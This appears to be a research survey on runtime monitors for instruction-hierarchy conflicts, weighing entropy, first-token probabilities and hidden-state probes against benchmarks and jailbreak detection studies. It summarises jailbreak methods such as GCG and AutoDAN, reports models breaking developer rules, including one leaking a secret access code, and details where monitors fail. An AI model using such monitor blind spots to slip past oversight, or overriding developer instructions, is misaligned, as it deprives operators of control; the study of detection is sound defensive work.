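# Detecting instruction-hierarchy conflicts at runtime from entropy, refusal probabilities, activations and answer length

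## Instruction conflicts and what a monitor would have to detect

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude takes instructions from more than one party. A developer who builds a product on the model writes a system message, which comes before the rest of the text and sets out what the product is for and how the model should answer. The user then types a request. The model receives both as one sequence of text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Most of the time the two are compatible, but when they contradict each other the model can follow only one. The usual rule for choosing is the instruction hierarchy, under which an instruction from a more trusted source, such as the developer, overrides a conflicting one from a less trusted source, such as the user.

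Models do not always keep to that rule. If an operator could detect at runtime that instructions conflicted, or that the model had resolved the conflict wrongly, they could withhold the answer or send it for a second check. Several measurements might help with this: how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, how much of that probability falls on words that begin a refusal, the pattern of its internal activations, the length of its answer, and how much the answer hedges. Whether any of these tracks instruction conflicts is an open question, and much of the published evidence comes from the related problem of detecting harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).

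Suppose a travel company connects a model to its booking software. In the system message, the company tells the model to reply only with a JSON object, a format of braces, quotation marks and named fields that other programs can read. A user writes, "Tell me in plain prose, no code and no brackets, which trains run to Lyon on Sunday." No reply can follow both instructions, so this is an instruction conflict, although neither the company nor the user means any harm. If the model sends a JSON object, it keeps to the hierarchy. If it writes a paragraph of prose, it commits a hierarchy violation by following the lower-ranked instruction, and the booking software probably fails to read the answer. A mixed answer, such as a paragraph of apology with a JSON object underneath, obeys neither instruction.

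### Who outranks whom

The name, and the idea in its current form, come from *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. They proposed that models rank system messages over user messages, and user messages over the output of tools such as a web search or an email reader, as Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava recount in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026). They also fine-tuned models on synthetic conflicts, which made the models more robust to conflicts, as Kariyappa and Suh note in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026). Their security-focused framing treats a jailbreak, a user's attempt to extract a secret system message and a malicious command hidden in a web page as cases of one failure, in which the model follows lower-ranked text over higher-ranked text. This is convenient for building defences, but it also encourages people to equate conflicts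 with attacks, and the JSON example shows that a conflict can occur without an attack.

OpenAI turned the ranking into public policy in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) lists six levels. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules come next, and OpenAI can vary them through its own messages. Developers rank third and users fourth. Guidelines rank fifth because context alone can override them. Tool outputs, quoted passages and the model's own earlier replies rank last and have no authority.

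OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision, published on October 29, 2026, that arranges the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The revision still ranks developers above users, so the travel company gets its JSON under either edition. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within those constraints. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew on a comparison of the old and new texts and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

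A detector that flags any two incompatible instructions will raise false alarms in at least two kinds of cases. First, a user's request is sometimes supposed to override a lower-ranked default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them. The model should generally comply, even though a default discourages abuse. Second, a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level, so a user who asks for prose and then for bullet points has just changed their mind.

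In OpenAI's scheme, OpenAI writes the "system" message and the company building the product writes the "developer" message. Most research papers instead call the product builder's text the system message, and the text below does the same.

### Four different things to detect

"Detecting an instruction conflict" can mean at least four things, and a method that manages one of them may be useless for the rest.

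A monitor might look for the presence of a conflict, which is a fact about the input and is settled before the model computes anything. For example, the Lyon traveller's request for prose might come after fifteen questions that the model has answered in JSON, and the model might produce a sixteenth JSON object simply by continuing the pattern. The input would still contain a conflict, even if nothing in the model's reasoning or activations marked it, the answer was correct and the traveller was an ordinary customer.

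The monitor might instead look for registration, meaning that the model's internal state or written reasoning represents two instructions as incompatible. A model can register a conflict where none exists. For example, a user asks the travel assistant to "explain in plain English" which ticket is cheaper. The model's reasoning goes back and forth over whether plain English rules out JSON, and then the model puts an English sentence inside a JSON field, which satisfies both instructions.

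A hierarchy violation is a property of the model's answer. It requires a conflict between instructions, but it can occur without an attacker and without the model registering the conflict. The developer's instruction to use JSON may be forty messages back, and the model may write its paragraph about Sunday trains without any sign of having taken that instruction into account. A program that checks only the output can't distinguish this from an ordinary failure to follow instructions, in which the model drops the developer's format although the user never objected to it. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran 32 models and model settings on control scenarios in which the user's request was compatible with the system message, and the models still failed 3.4% of them on average.

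The last target is an attack. Someone asks the travel assistant for working ransomware, formatted as JSON. The system message doesn't mention malware and the request follows the required format, so the developer's and user's instructions don't conflict. OpenAI would count the request as a conflict with its own top-level rules, but that conflict is between the user and OpenAI. The model refuses in a well-formed JSON object. An attack detector should flag this case, but a detector of developer–user conflicts should not.

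Evidence that a signal detects one of these targets is not evidence that it detects another. A detector that catches nearly every ransomware request could do no better than chance on the prose request, since the traveller's message has no harmful vocabulary or suspicious framing and gives a model little reason to start a refusal. Two of the targets may well be correlated in a particular collection of prompts, but this has to be measured on those two targets and may not hold in another collection.

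The targets also differ in how reliably they can be checked. Researchers who write the prompts know which ones contain a conflict or an attack. They can establish a violation by running code on the answer, for example to see whether it parses as JSON. Registration has no such test, only indirect evidence from the model's written reasoning and readings of its internal activations.

Even the presence of a conflict is harder to label than the JSON case suggests. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of a system message that forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an incoming email whose sender asks when the next model will be released. No monitor can label this email from its text alone, because the label depends on what the user has asked for. If the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, the email is just material to report. If the user has asked the model to answer new emails,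 it implies an instruction to reveal the date, which conflicts with the system message.

### Probabilities, hidden states and detector scores

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z*ᵢ is that token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks a token from this distribution and appends it to the text before the next step.

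In the train example, the first token of the answer largely determines its format. An opening brace will almost certainly be followed by JSON, and the word "There" by prose. A model might assign a probability of 0.55 to the brace and 0.35 to "There", or 0.99 to either one, and a runtime signal could detect that difference. This is more complicated for reasoning models, which write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before the answer. Such a model may have settled on a format hundreds of tokens before the answer begins.

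Before computing logits, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, at every token position. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input or the coming answer from these vectors. Some commercial interfaces expose a few of the next-token probabilities, but a probe needs the hidden states, which are generally available only to whoever runs the model.

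Whichever signal a monitor uses, it converts the signal to a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the real cases (positives) but also flags more of the harmless ones (negatives). The ROC curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 when the scores are no better than chance and 1 when they separate the two groups perfectly.

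The area under a ROC curve does not account for how rare positives are, and rarity is often the main difficulty for a monitor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests contain a conflict, and a detector catches 95 of them while falsely flagging 10% of the other 9,900. Those rates look good on a ROC curve, but the detector raises 990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. A precision-recall curve shows this problem because it plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against recall, the share of positives caught. For a detector that guesses at random, the area under this curve is about equal to the share of positives in the data, which is 0.01 in this example but 0.5 in a test set that is half conflicts. A precision-recall area of 0.8 therefore means little without knowing the share of conflicts in the test set.

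The false-alarm rate in the example, 10%, is called FPR95, the share of negatives flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of positives. Two detectors with the same ROC area can have quite different FPR95s, because the area also averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

### How often models break the hierarchy

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of rules that cannot both hold: English or French, all capitals or all lowercase, at least 300 words or fewer than 50, at least ten sentences or fewer than five, and two pairs about using or avoiding given keywords. They put one rule in the system message, which has priority, and its opposite in the user message with the task. Each rule took a turn in the system message, which made 1,200 prompts. Code then checked which rule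 the answer obeyed. They repeated the test with longer, more realistic wording, with the task repeated in both messages, and with a system message stating that the model must always follow the system rule.

| Model | Followed a lone rule (%) | Followed only the system message's rule in a conflict (%) | Mentioned the conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
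| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 16.4 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 29.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 40.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 45.8 | 2.2 |

The first column gives results for the short prompts, the second averages over all the conflict layouts and both wordings, and the third comes from the plainest layout. The models are from 2024, so the numbers are out of date. Subtracting a figure in the second column from 100 overstates the rate of hierarchy violations, because the remainder includes answers that satisfied neither rule, such as text in mixed case or an English answer with a French translation attached. Geng and colleagues counted these answers separately.

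The same study also measured which rule models followed when they mentioned the conflict. GPT-4o followed the user's rule in only 0.7% of the answers that mentioned the conflict, but it followed neither rule in just over half of them. Llama 3.1 8B followed the user's rule in 50.3% of such answers, the system message's rule in only 20.4%, and neither in the rest. A monitor that assumed the model had resolved the conflict correctly whenever it mentioned it would have been wrong about four times in five on Llama.

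Geng and colleagues also tested which rule each model preferred when both appeared in the user's message, with neither ranked above the other. Their bias score is (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of answers obeying each rule. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, and its absolute value often exceeded 0.5. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals and long answers to short ones, at least when length was counted in sentences. So a model can obey the system message merely because it asks for what the model would do anyway.

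Despite their poor showing, the models could rank two rules when told which to prefer. Geng and colleagues also labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated which took priority. With that guidance in the user's message, obedience to the preferred rule rose to between 52% and 81%. Placing a rule in the system message without such guidance was a weak cue.

A system message differs from a user message in its position, chat role and label. Laddha and colleagues (2026) varied these separately while keeping the wording fixed, across 1,080 scenarios and 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). When an instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the instruction when they acted at all. In tasks about calling tools and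 writing files, every model followed the instruction less often when it was in the real system message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split across eight models. Some favour the system message, some do the reverse, and for others the channel makes no difference.

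The order of the instructions also affects which one takes precedence. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in the same message, the first took precedence between 72% and 95% of the time. A study of hierarchy signals therefore needs a same-channel control, a version of each test with both instructions in one message. Without it, a signal that the model is about to override the earlier instruction can be mistaken for a signal that it is about to override the developer's.

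Other benchmarks cover a wider range of instruction sources. IHEval, which Zhihan Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, covers system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. ManyIH, by Jingyu Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses tags in the prompt to declare up to twelve ranks. Declaring ranks explicitly does not make smaller models follow them reliably. Laddha and colleagues ran their own tagged test on 14 models, and for every model their data ruled out that it followed even a two-rank order in 95% or more of usable replies. IH-Challenge, by Chuan Guo and colleagues (2026), is mainly for training models to respect the ranking.

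The best recent models do far better than those of 2024. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer wrote 499 scenarios in which system and user messages conflict, with rules about wording, permitted topics, secrecy, faithful reporting and tool use. The 32 configurations they tested obeyed the system message 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 reached 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B 95.6% and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. These rates are not comparable with the Control Illusion figures, because the rules are different and a refusal can count as a pass where the system message only prohibits something.

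Average compliance hides large differences between rules. Models kept to permitted topics and stances 93.8% of the time but obeyed a blanket ban on calling tools only 53.2% of the time. Compliance also varied with wording. In the scenarios that allowed the comparison, models followed the bare rule in 78.3% of cases, and in 93.2% when the system message added clauses against attempts to override it. With a stricter version that also prescribed the exact refusal, the pass rate was 85.0%. This drop may not mean that models broke the original rule more often, because an answer also had to give the prescribed refusal correctly to pass.

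The better a model complies with the instruction hierarchy, the more a violation detector's usefulness depends on its false-alarm rate on ordinary requests. All of those 499 scenarios contain a conflict, but most requests to a real product presumably do not. If one request in a hundred did, a model that failed 1.7% of conflicts, as GPT 5.4 did, would commit about 1.7 violations in every 10,000 requests. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about a hundred false alarms over the same requests.

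### Where the failure happens

Violations with different causes look the same from outside. In June 2026, Kariyappa and Suh, two researchers at NVIDIA, tried to find the cause by reading reasoning traces. They start by formally defining what a compliant model has to work out. Let *I* be the set of all instructions in the conversation, each with the rank of the message it came from. The active set *A* is *I* without the instructions that conflict with a higher-ranked one. In the train example, *I* contains "reply only with JSON", "use plain prose, no brackets" and "list the Sunday trains to Lyon". The second conflicts with the first and ranks below it, so *A* contains the JSON rule and the request for train times.

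A correct answer takes three steps, and the model can fail at each. It has to identify the relevant instructions, and has failed if the JSON rule is missing from the trace or misstated there. It then has to resolve the conflict, and has failed if the trace includes both demands but gives priority to the user's. Finally, it has to carry out the decision. Kariyappa and Suh call it a realisation failure when the trace ends with a decision to use JSON but the answer is in prose.

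They found real examples of this last kind. In one test, the system message defined a secret access code, "noragrets", and forbade the model to include it in any response. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model correctly noted the constraint in its reasoning trace, but then wrote pseudocode that included the access code.

To see how the failures are distributed, Kariyappa and Suh took conflicts from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the conflicting user message, changing only the distance between them. At each distance, they tested 541 conflicts over output rules such as casing, word counts and bullet counts, and 1,860 over safety rules such as guarding a password. They used the reasoning models Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. IHEval's code checked whether each answer complied, and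 a language model then read the traces of the failures and assigned each to the first step that had gone wrong.

Failures generally became more common with distance, especially on the output rules, and the type of failure also changed. With no inserted exchanges, Qwen3.6 mostly failed at resolution, choosing the wrong instruction even though its traces contained both. As the conversation grew, an increasing share of its failures were in identification. Gemma 4 shifted the same way, but from a much lower failure rate. The safety conflicts did not follow this pattern. Gemma 4 stayed highly compliant at every distance, Qwen3.6 still failed mainly at resolution, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures rose modestly and were mostly realisation failures like the leaked access code.

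The counts don't separate identification from resolution as clearly as the definitions do. If the model quotes both instructions but misses that they clash, the main text calls this a resolution failure, while the scoring rule in the appendix calls it an identification failure. Some of the growth in identification failures could therefore come from traces in which the model quotes both the JSON rule and the request for prose but never connects them. The difference matters little for a monitor, because in both cases the model has not registered a conflict.

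In a smaller experiment, the effect of distance was steep. The system message told Gemma 4 to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange between the two messages, and never with eight. Even when it no longer followed the English rule, the model could still read it, since it identified the conflict almost perfectly when a separate prompt asked about it directly. Kariyappa and Suh go on to build a self-monitoring method on this ability.

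This limits what a runtime signal can do. Several of the candidate signals assume that when two instructions conflict, the model's uncertainty will show up as flatter probabilities, some weight on refusal words or a hedge in the answer. That may hold for resolution failures, where the model has identified both instructions, though a model can also choose wrongly with complete confidence. In realisation failures, any uncertainty may be resolved before the answer begins, and only the answer itself shows the violation. If the model never identified the developer's instruction, it treats the request for prose as an ordinary request, and there is no reason to expect its probabilities to differ from those of a model whose developer never mentioned JSON.

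Kariyappa and Suh treat a reasoning trace as evidence of what the model computed, not as a faithful record of it. A trace that omits the JSON rule does not prove that the hidden states contain no sign of the rule, and a probe might still find one. But the model's output is least likely to show signs of a conflict in the failures that grow with the length of the conversation, and developers most need a warning in long conversations.

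## Entropy of the model's output

If two instructions pull a model towards different answers, its probability for the next token may be split between them. Output entropy measures how widely that probability is spread. A monitor can compute it almost for free, since the model produces the probabilities anyway. At a given position in the answer it is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. If *n* tokens share the probability, entropy is highest, at log *n*, when they share it equally.

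In the train example, the developer requires JSON and the user asks for prose. Suppose for simplicity that the answer can start only with a brace or the word "There". The first three rows below are versions of that case.

| Probabilities of the first token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Eight equally likely openings, no conflict | 2.08 |

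The last row could represent a user who asks for some thoughts on Lyon, with no system message. The answer might begin in eight ways that differ only in wording. Its entropy is three times that of a perfectly balanced conflict, so any threshold low enough to catch the conflict would also flag this request.

Entropy also does not depend on which token is more probable. It is 0.06 whether the model has a 0.99 probability of answering in prose, which breaks the developer's rule, or a 0.99 probability of answering in JSON, which follows it. Because a confident violation scores the same as a confident correct answer, entropy can at best show that the model has not settled on an opening.

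Real distributions have a long tail of unlikely tokens, which affects the entropy. If a model gives 0.55 to the brace and 0.35 to "There", the entropy is 0.93 when one other token has the remaining 0.10, but 1.62 when a thousand tokens share it equally. Entropy also depends on temperature, the number by which the software divides the logits before turning them into probabilities. A 90/10 split at temperature 1 has an entropy of 0.33. The same logits give 0.07 at temperature 0.5 and 0.56 at temperature 2. A monitor therefore has to compute entropy at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the product uses to generate answers.

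A model's compliance rate is a poor guide to its entropy. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B obeyed only the system message's rule in about 10% of conflicts. A model could reach this rate by giving the system's rule a probability of 0.10 on every prompt, with an entropy of 0.33 nats each time. It could also reach it with near-zero entropy, by being nearly certain on every prompt but choosing the system's rule on only one in ten and the user's rule or neither on the others.

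### Where entropy occurs in an answer

The example so far covers only the first token, but most monitors would process a whole answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how entropy is distributed over long stretches of text in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They gave Qwen3-8B mathematics competition problems, with its reasoning mode on, and collected more than a million tokens. Of these, 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672.

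That upper figure is just under 0.69, the entropy of an even two-way split. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, with no instruction conflict, about one token in five is therefore as uncertain as an even choice between JSON and prose. The tokens with the highest average entropy were words that redirect the reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". Those with the lowest finished a word, a formula or a piece of code. Wang and colleagues also varied the temperature separately for the two groups, and lowering it at the high-entropy tokens reduced the model's scores far more than lowering it elsewhere. High entropy does seem to mark points where the reasoning could take different routes, but these are usually different ways of doing the task.

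Averaging entropy over the whole answer dilutes such a local signal. In a 300-token answer, an even choice between two options at the first token adds only 0.69/300, or about 0.002 nats, to the average. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rejects average entropy as a way to pick training examples because it masks local signals in long sequences. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution, but a reasonably long reasoning trace will contain some token with entropy above 0.69 nats for reasons unrelated to a conflict.

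A more promising approach is to measure entropy only where the choice has to appear. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) does this for models that turn plain-language requests into network configurations. It gives each word the entropy of its most uncertain token, then averages separately over the vendor's fixed keywords and over the values the user is supposed to specify. High entropy on the values suggests that the request left something out, while high entropy on the keywords suggests uncertainty about the task or syntax.

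The right position to measure entropy for an instruction conflict depends on the rule. A conflict over whether to answer in JSON, capitals or French should show up in the first token or two. For a ban on calling tools, the relevant positions are wherever a call might begin. If one instruction demands at least 300 words and another sets a limit of 50, any uncertainty would be spread over every point where the model could stop. A monitor for a general product would need information about the rule to select where to measure.

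Even at the right position, harmless variation in wording can look like uncertainty. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a model that starts a step with the word "At". The word has a probability of only 0.252, but the model is unlikely to be unsure of its reasoning there.

### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy is meant to remove the effect of wording. The software samples several complete answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy over the groups. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a version in which a separate language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers share a group if each implies the other with a probability above 0.5. The probability of a group is its share of the samples. If seven answers out of ten fall into one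 group and three into another, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats.

Semantic entropy solves the problem of the eight openings, but it requires generating several answers. It also fails on the train example, because the seven JSON objects and three paragraphs list the same trains. A good judge would put all ten in one group, and the score would be zero. The instructions conflict over format, which the method is designed to ignore. An operator could instead group the answers by whether they parse as JSON, but could also run that check on just the one answer the model is about to send. Semantic entropy is better suited to conflicts over content, such as when a system message forbids revealing a password and a user asks for it.

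A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero semantic entropy. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* therefore pairs semantic entropy with the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a representative answer, which can be high even when all the samples give the same answer. Neither score would detect a model that breaks the developer's rule in every sample while assigning high probability to each token.

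### Predicting whether a model follows instructions

In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether entropy can detect when a model drops an instruction that nothing else opposes, a simpler failure than a hierarchy violation. Across four models, the average token entropy of the answers had ROC areas between 0.44 and 0.50, no better than chance.

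Heo and colleagues also identified two confounds, answer length and content quality. Both can vary with whether an answer follows the instruction, so an uncertainty score may reflect them instead. They consider semantic entropy poorly suited to the task. Answers with quite different meanings can all obey an instruction such as "use no commas", so disagreement among samples is a poor indicator of obedience. Classifiers trained on hidden states did better than entropy but still performed poorly on subtle errors.

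Later work found similar results. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would satisfy rules that code can check. For each of two Qwen models, they used 600 prompts on which the model had succeeded and 600 on which it had failed. The perplexity of the prompt, which measures how unlikely its text is under the model, gave ROC areas of 0.497 and 0.529. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 gave 0.549 and 0.518, while a probe on hidden states reached about 0.76 on both models.

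Prompt perplexity is a different quantity from output entropy, and neither study included instruction conflicts. A conflict might still raise output entropy in a way that an ordinary failure to follow an instruction does not. But an operator cannot assume that entropy will be high when a model is about to drop an instruction, because the average entropy of the answer does not indicate whether the model will follow ordinary instructions.

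### First-token probabilities and jailbreaks

Entropy has done better at detecting jailbreaks. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed that the first token of the answer had higher entropy on jailbreak prompts than on harmless ones. One or two candidates usually had most of the probability on harmless prompts, while more candidates were plausible on jailbreak prompts.

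Their method, Single Pass Detection, uses more information than entropy alone. At each of the first five tokens of the answer, it takes the 50 highest probabilities and converts them to negative logarithms. The resulting 250 numbers go to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. The harmless examples were everyday requests from AlpacaEval, such as a recipe, and factual questions from a dataset called QNLI. The jailbreaks came from four automated methods:

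- GCG appends a string of optimised gibberish to a harmful request.
- AutoDAN evolves a long role-playing introduction.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until it works.
- PAP wraps the request in persuasion.

On Llama 2 7B, the classifier caught 99.8% of jailbreaks and flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts, though only GCG and AutoDAN produced enough working jailbreaks to test. On Vicuna 13B, which had less thorough safety training, it caught 93.7% of jailbreaks and flagged 11.8% of harmless prompts. OpenAI's interface showed only the five most likely tokens, so Candogan and colleagues used those five at each of the first 25 positions. They caught between 85% and 91% of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and flagged between 9.5% and 13.3% of harmless prompts. The GPT-4 test had only 40 jailbreaks.

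For these tests, the researchers kept only jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, and they included no harmful requests in plain wording. The positives therefore differ from the negatives in having a harmful topic, an adversarial wrapper and a model that is about to comply. High accuracy does not show which of these three differences the classifier detects.

One possible explanation is the opening phrase, because GCG and AutoDAN both push the model to begin with "Sure, here is". To test this, Candogan and colleagues told Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless questions with the same phrase. It did so in 96.5% of cases, and the false-alarm rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, so the classifier was evidently not just recognising the phrase. The result also shows that a harmless instruction about how to begin an answer can change the score a lot. A system message that requires JSON is such an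 instruction, so a threshold set on ordinary chat might not work for the travel company's product.

The classifier also transferred poorly between attack types. The table shows the share of jailbreaks it detected on Vicuna after training on only one attack type.

| Tested on | Trained on GCG (%) | Trained on AutoDAN (%) | Trained on PAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| AutoDAN | 0.0 | 98.5 | 13.3 |
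| PAIR | 5.3 | 0.0 | 82.7 |
| PAP | 36.0 | 2.5 | 84.0 |

Training the classifier on either GCG or AutoDAN gave a score of zero on the other, which suggests that it learned a separate pattern in the first few tokens for each attack. The type of support vector machine used may explain part of this, because it tends to draw its boundary closely around the training examples. Even so, the method's success does not establish a general link between attacks and high entropy. The Vicuna classifier also flagged 67.6% of harmless prompts from coding tasks it had not seen in training. Adding 200 coding examples to the training data cut this to 8.6%. The Llama 2 classifier flagged only 0.2% without the added examples.

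Candogan and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why GCG changes the distribution. The attack searches for text that makes an opening such as "Sure" more likely by minimising −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of that target token. The gradient of this loss with respect to the target's logit is *p* − 1, which is negative. With respect to any other token's logit, it is that token's probability, which is positive. Each step of the search therefore tends to raise the target's logit and lower the rest. They present this as intuition, not proof, and it cannot fully explain the change. Taken to its limit, the process would put all the probability on "Sure" and reduce the entropy to zero, yet they observed higher entropy.

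A likely reason is that the search stops as soon as the attack works, when "Sure" is more likely than the words that begin a refusal but those words still have some probability. That would resemble a partly resolved conflict between the request and the model's safety training. A request for prose has no optimised wording and gives the model no reason to refuse, so it would lack both sources of spread.

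### Entropy over the tokens of the prompt

A monitor can also compute entropy before the answer begins, because a language model produces a next-token distribution at every position of the prompt. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used these distributions to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They obtained the distributions from intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to logits directly to a layer's hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. This gave them one entropy value per prompt token at each of eight layers.

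They then asked whether entropy rises or falls along the prompt. Their best measure, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. Another, Kendall's τ, is the rank correlation between entropy and token position. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of assistant conversations, and the benign part of WildJailbreak. Most of their results come from a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

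| ROC area | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, ordinary harmless prompts | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, ordinary harmless prompts | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| Average entropy at the final layer, ordinary harmless prompts | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
| Average entropy of the first three tokens at the final layer, ordinary harmless prompts | 0.880 | 0.915 | 0.630 |

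Entropy tended to fall over the course of harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen, but tended to rise on Gemma. The method needs no trained classifier, but it needs labelled examples to establish the direction of change for each model. Nikolenko and colleagues note that further fine-tuning could change that direction.

The third row uses hard negatives, harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste". All three areas are below 0.5, worse than chance. On Llama and Qwen, the signal ranked a harmless prompt from this set as more harmful than a harmful one about two times in three. Against StrongREJECT alone, the area on Llama was 0.09. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. They regard this poor result as more a diagnostic finding than a failure,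 because most real requests are routine and look nothing like these prompts.

That defence is partly reasonable for a filter on everyday traffic, but not for a conflict detector, where hard negatives are the normal case. For example, a traveller who asks for "plain prose, no brackets" contradicts the JSON rule, while one who asks for "plain English, no jargon" does not, even though the two requests are worded almost identically.

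Prompt length could account for some of the original separation. A consistent trend is more likely to arise by chance in a short prompt. Three values in random order steadily rise or fall one time in three, while fifty almost never do. The maximum entropy over a prompt also tends to grow with the number of tokens, because there are more values to choose from. On Llama, the maximum at layer 0, the first layer measured, had a ROC area of 0.930 on its own. The model has done little processing by that layer, so the result suggests a difference in length or vocabulary more than a recognition of harmful intent.

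Style probably contributes too. The last row of the table uses only the first three tokens of the prompt. The model reads from left to right, so its distributions at those positions cannot depend on later tokens. The three tokens might be a harmless opening such as "Write a tutorial", yet they separate the groups almost as well as the average over the whole prompt. The simplest explanation is that the two groups of prompts begin differently, with more commands in one and more questions or greetings in the other. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length, tokenisation and linguistic ambiguity all affect the entropy, and they leave comparisons with detectors based on length, vocabulary or topic to future work.

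The appendix also weakens the claim that the useful signal lies in trends at middle layers. Average entropy at the final layer does nearly as well as monotonicity on Llama and Qwen, and it requires no access to intermediate layers. Both measures are weaker on Gemma. The study also did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer, so it covers detecting harmful requests, not successful jailbreaks.

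In a deployed product, every request to the travel assistant begins with the same system message, which may be hundreds of tokens long, so a trend computed over the whole input would mostly describe that message. A trend computed over only the user's turn would be noisy because it would cover just a dozen or so tokens.

### Contradictions inside a prompt

No published study appears to have measured output entropy on prompts that differ only in whether the system message and the user conflict. The closest measurement concerns contradictory examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models several worked examples of a hidden rule, such as an unknown symbol that stands for addition, and asked the models to apply it. They then corrupted one example to fit a different rule, such as multiplication, while keeping the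 correct examples in a clear majority.

One bad example cut accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. In 81% of the addition problems where the corruption turned Qwen3-4B's correct answer into a wrong one, the model had used the corrupted rule. The contradiction clearly affected the model, but its average entropy rose only from 0.0952 to 0.1161 nats, with standard deviations near 0.02. If those deviations describe the spread across prompts, entropy would rank a contradictory prompt above a clean one roughly three times in four, which is better than chance but far less reliable than a monitor needs to be.

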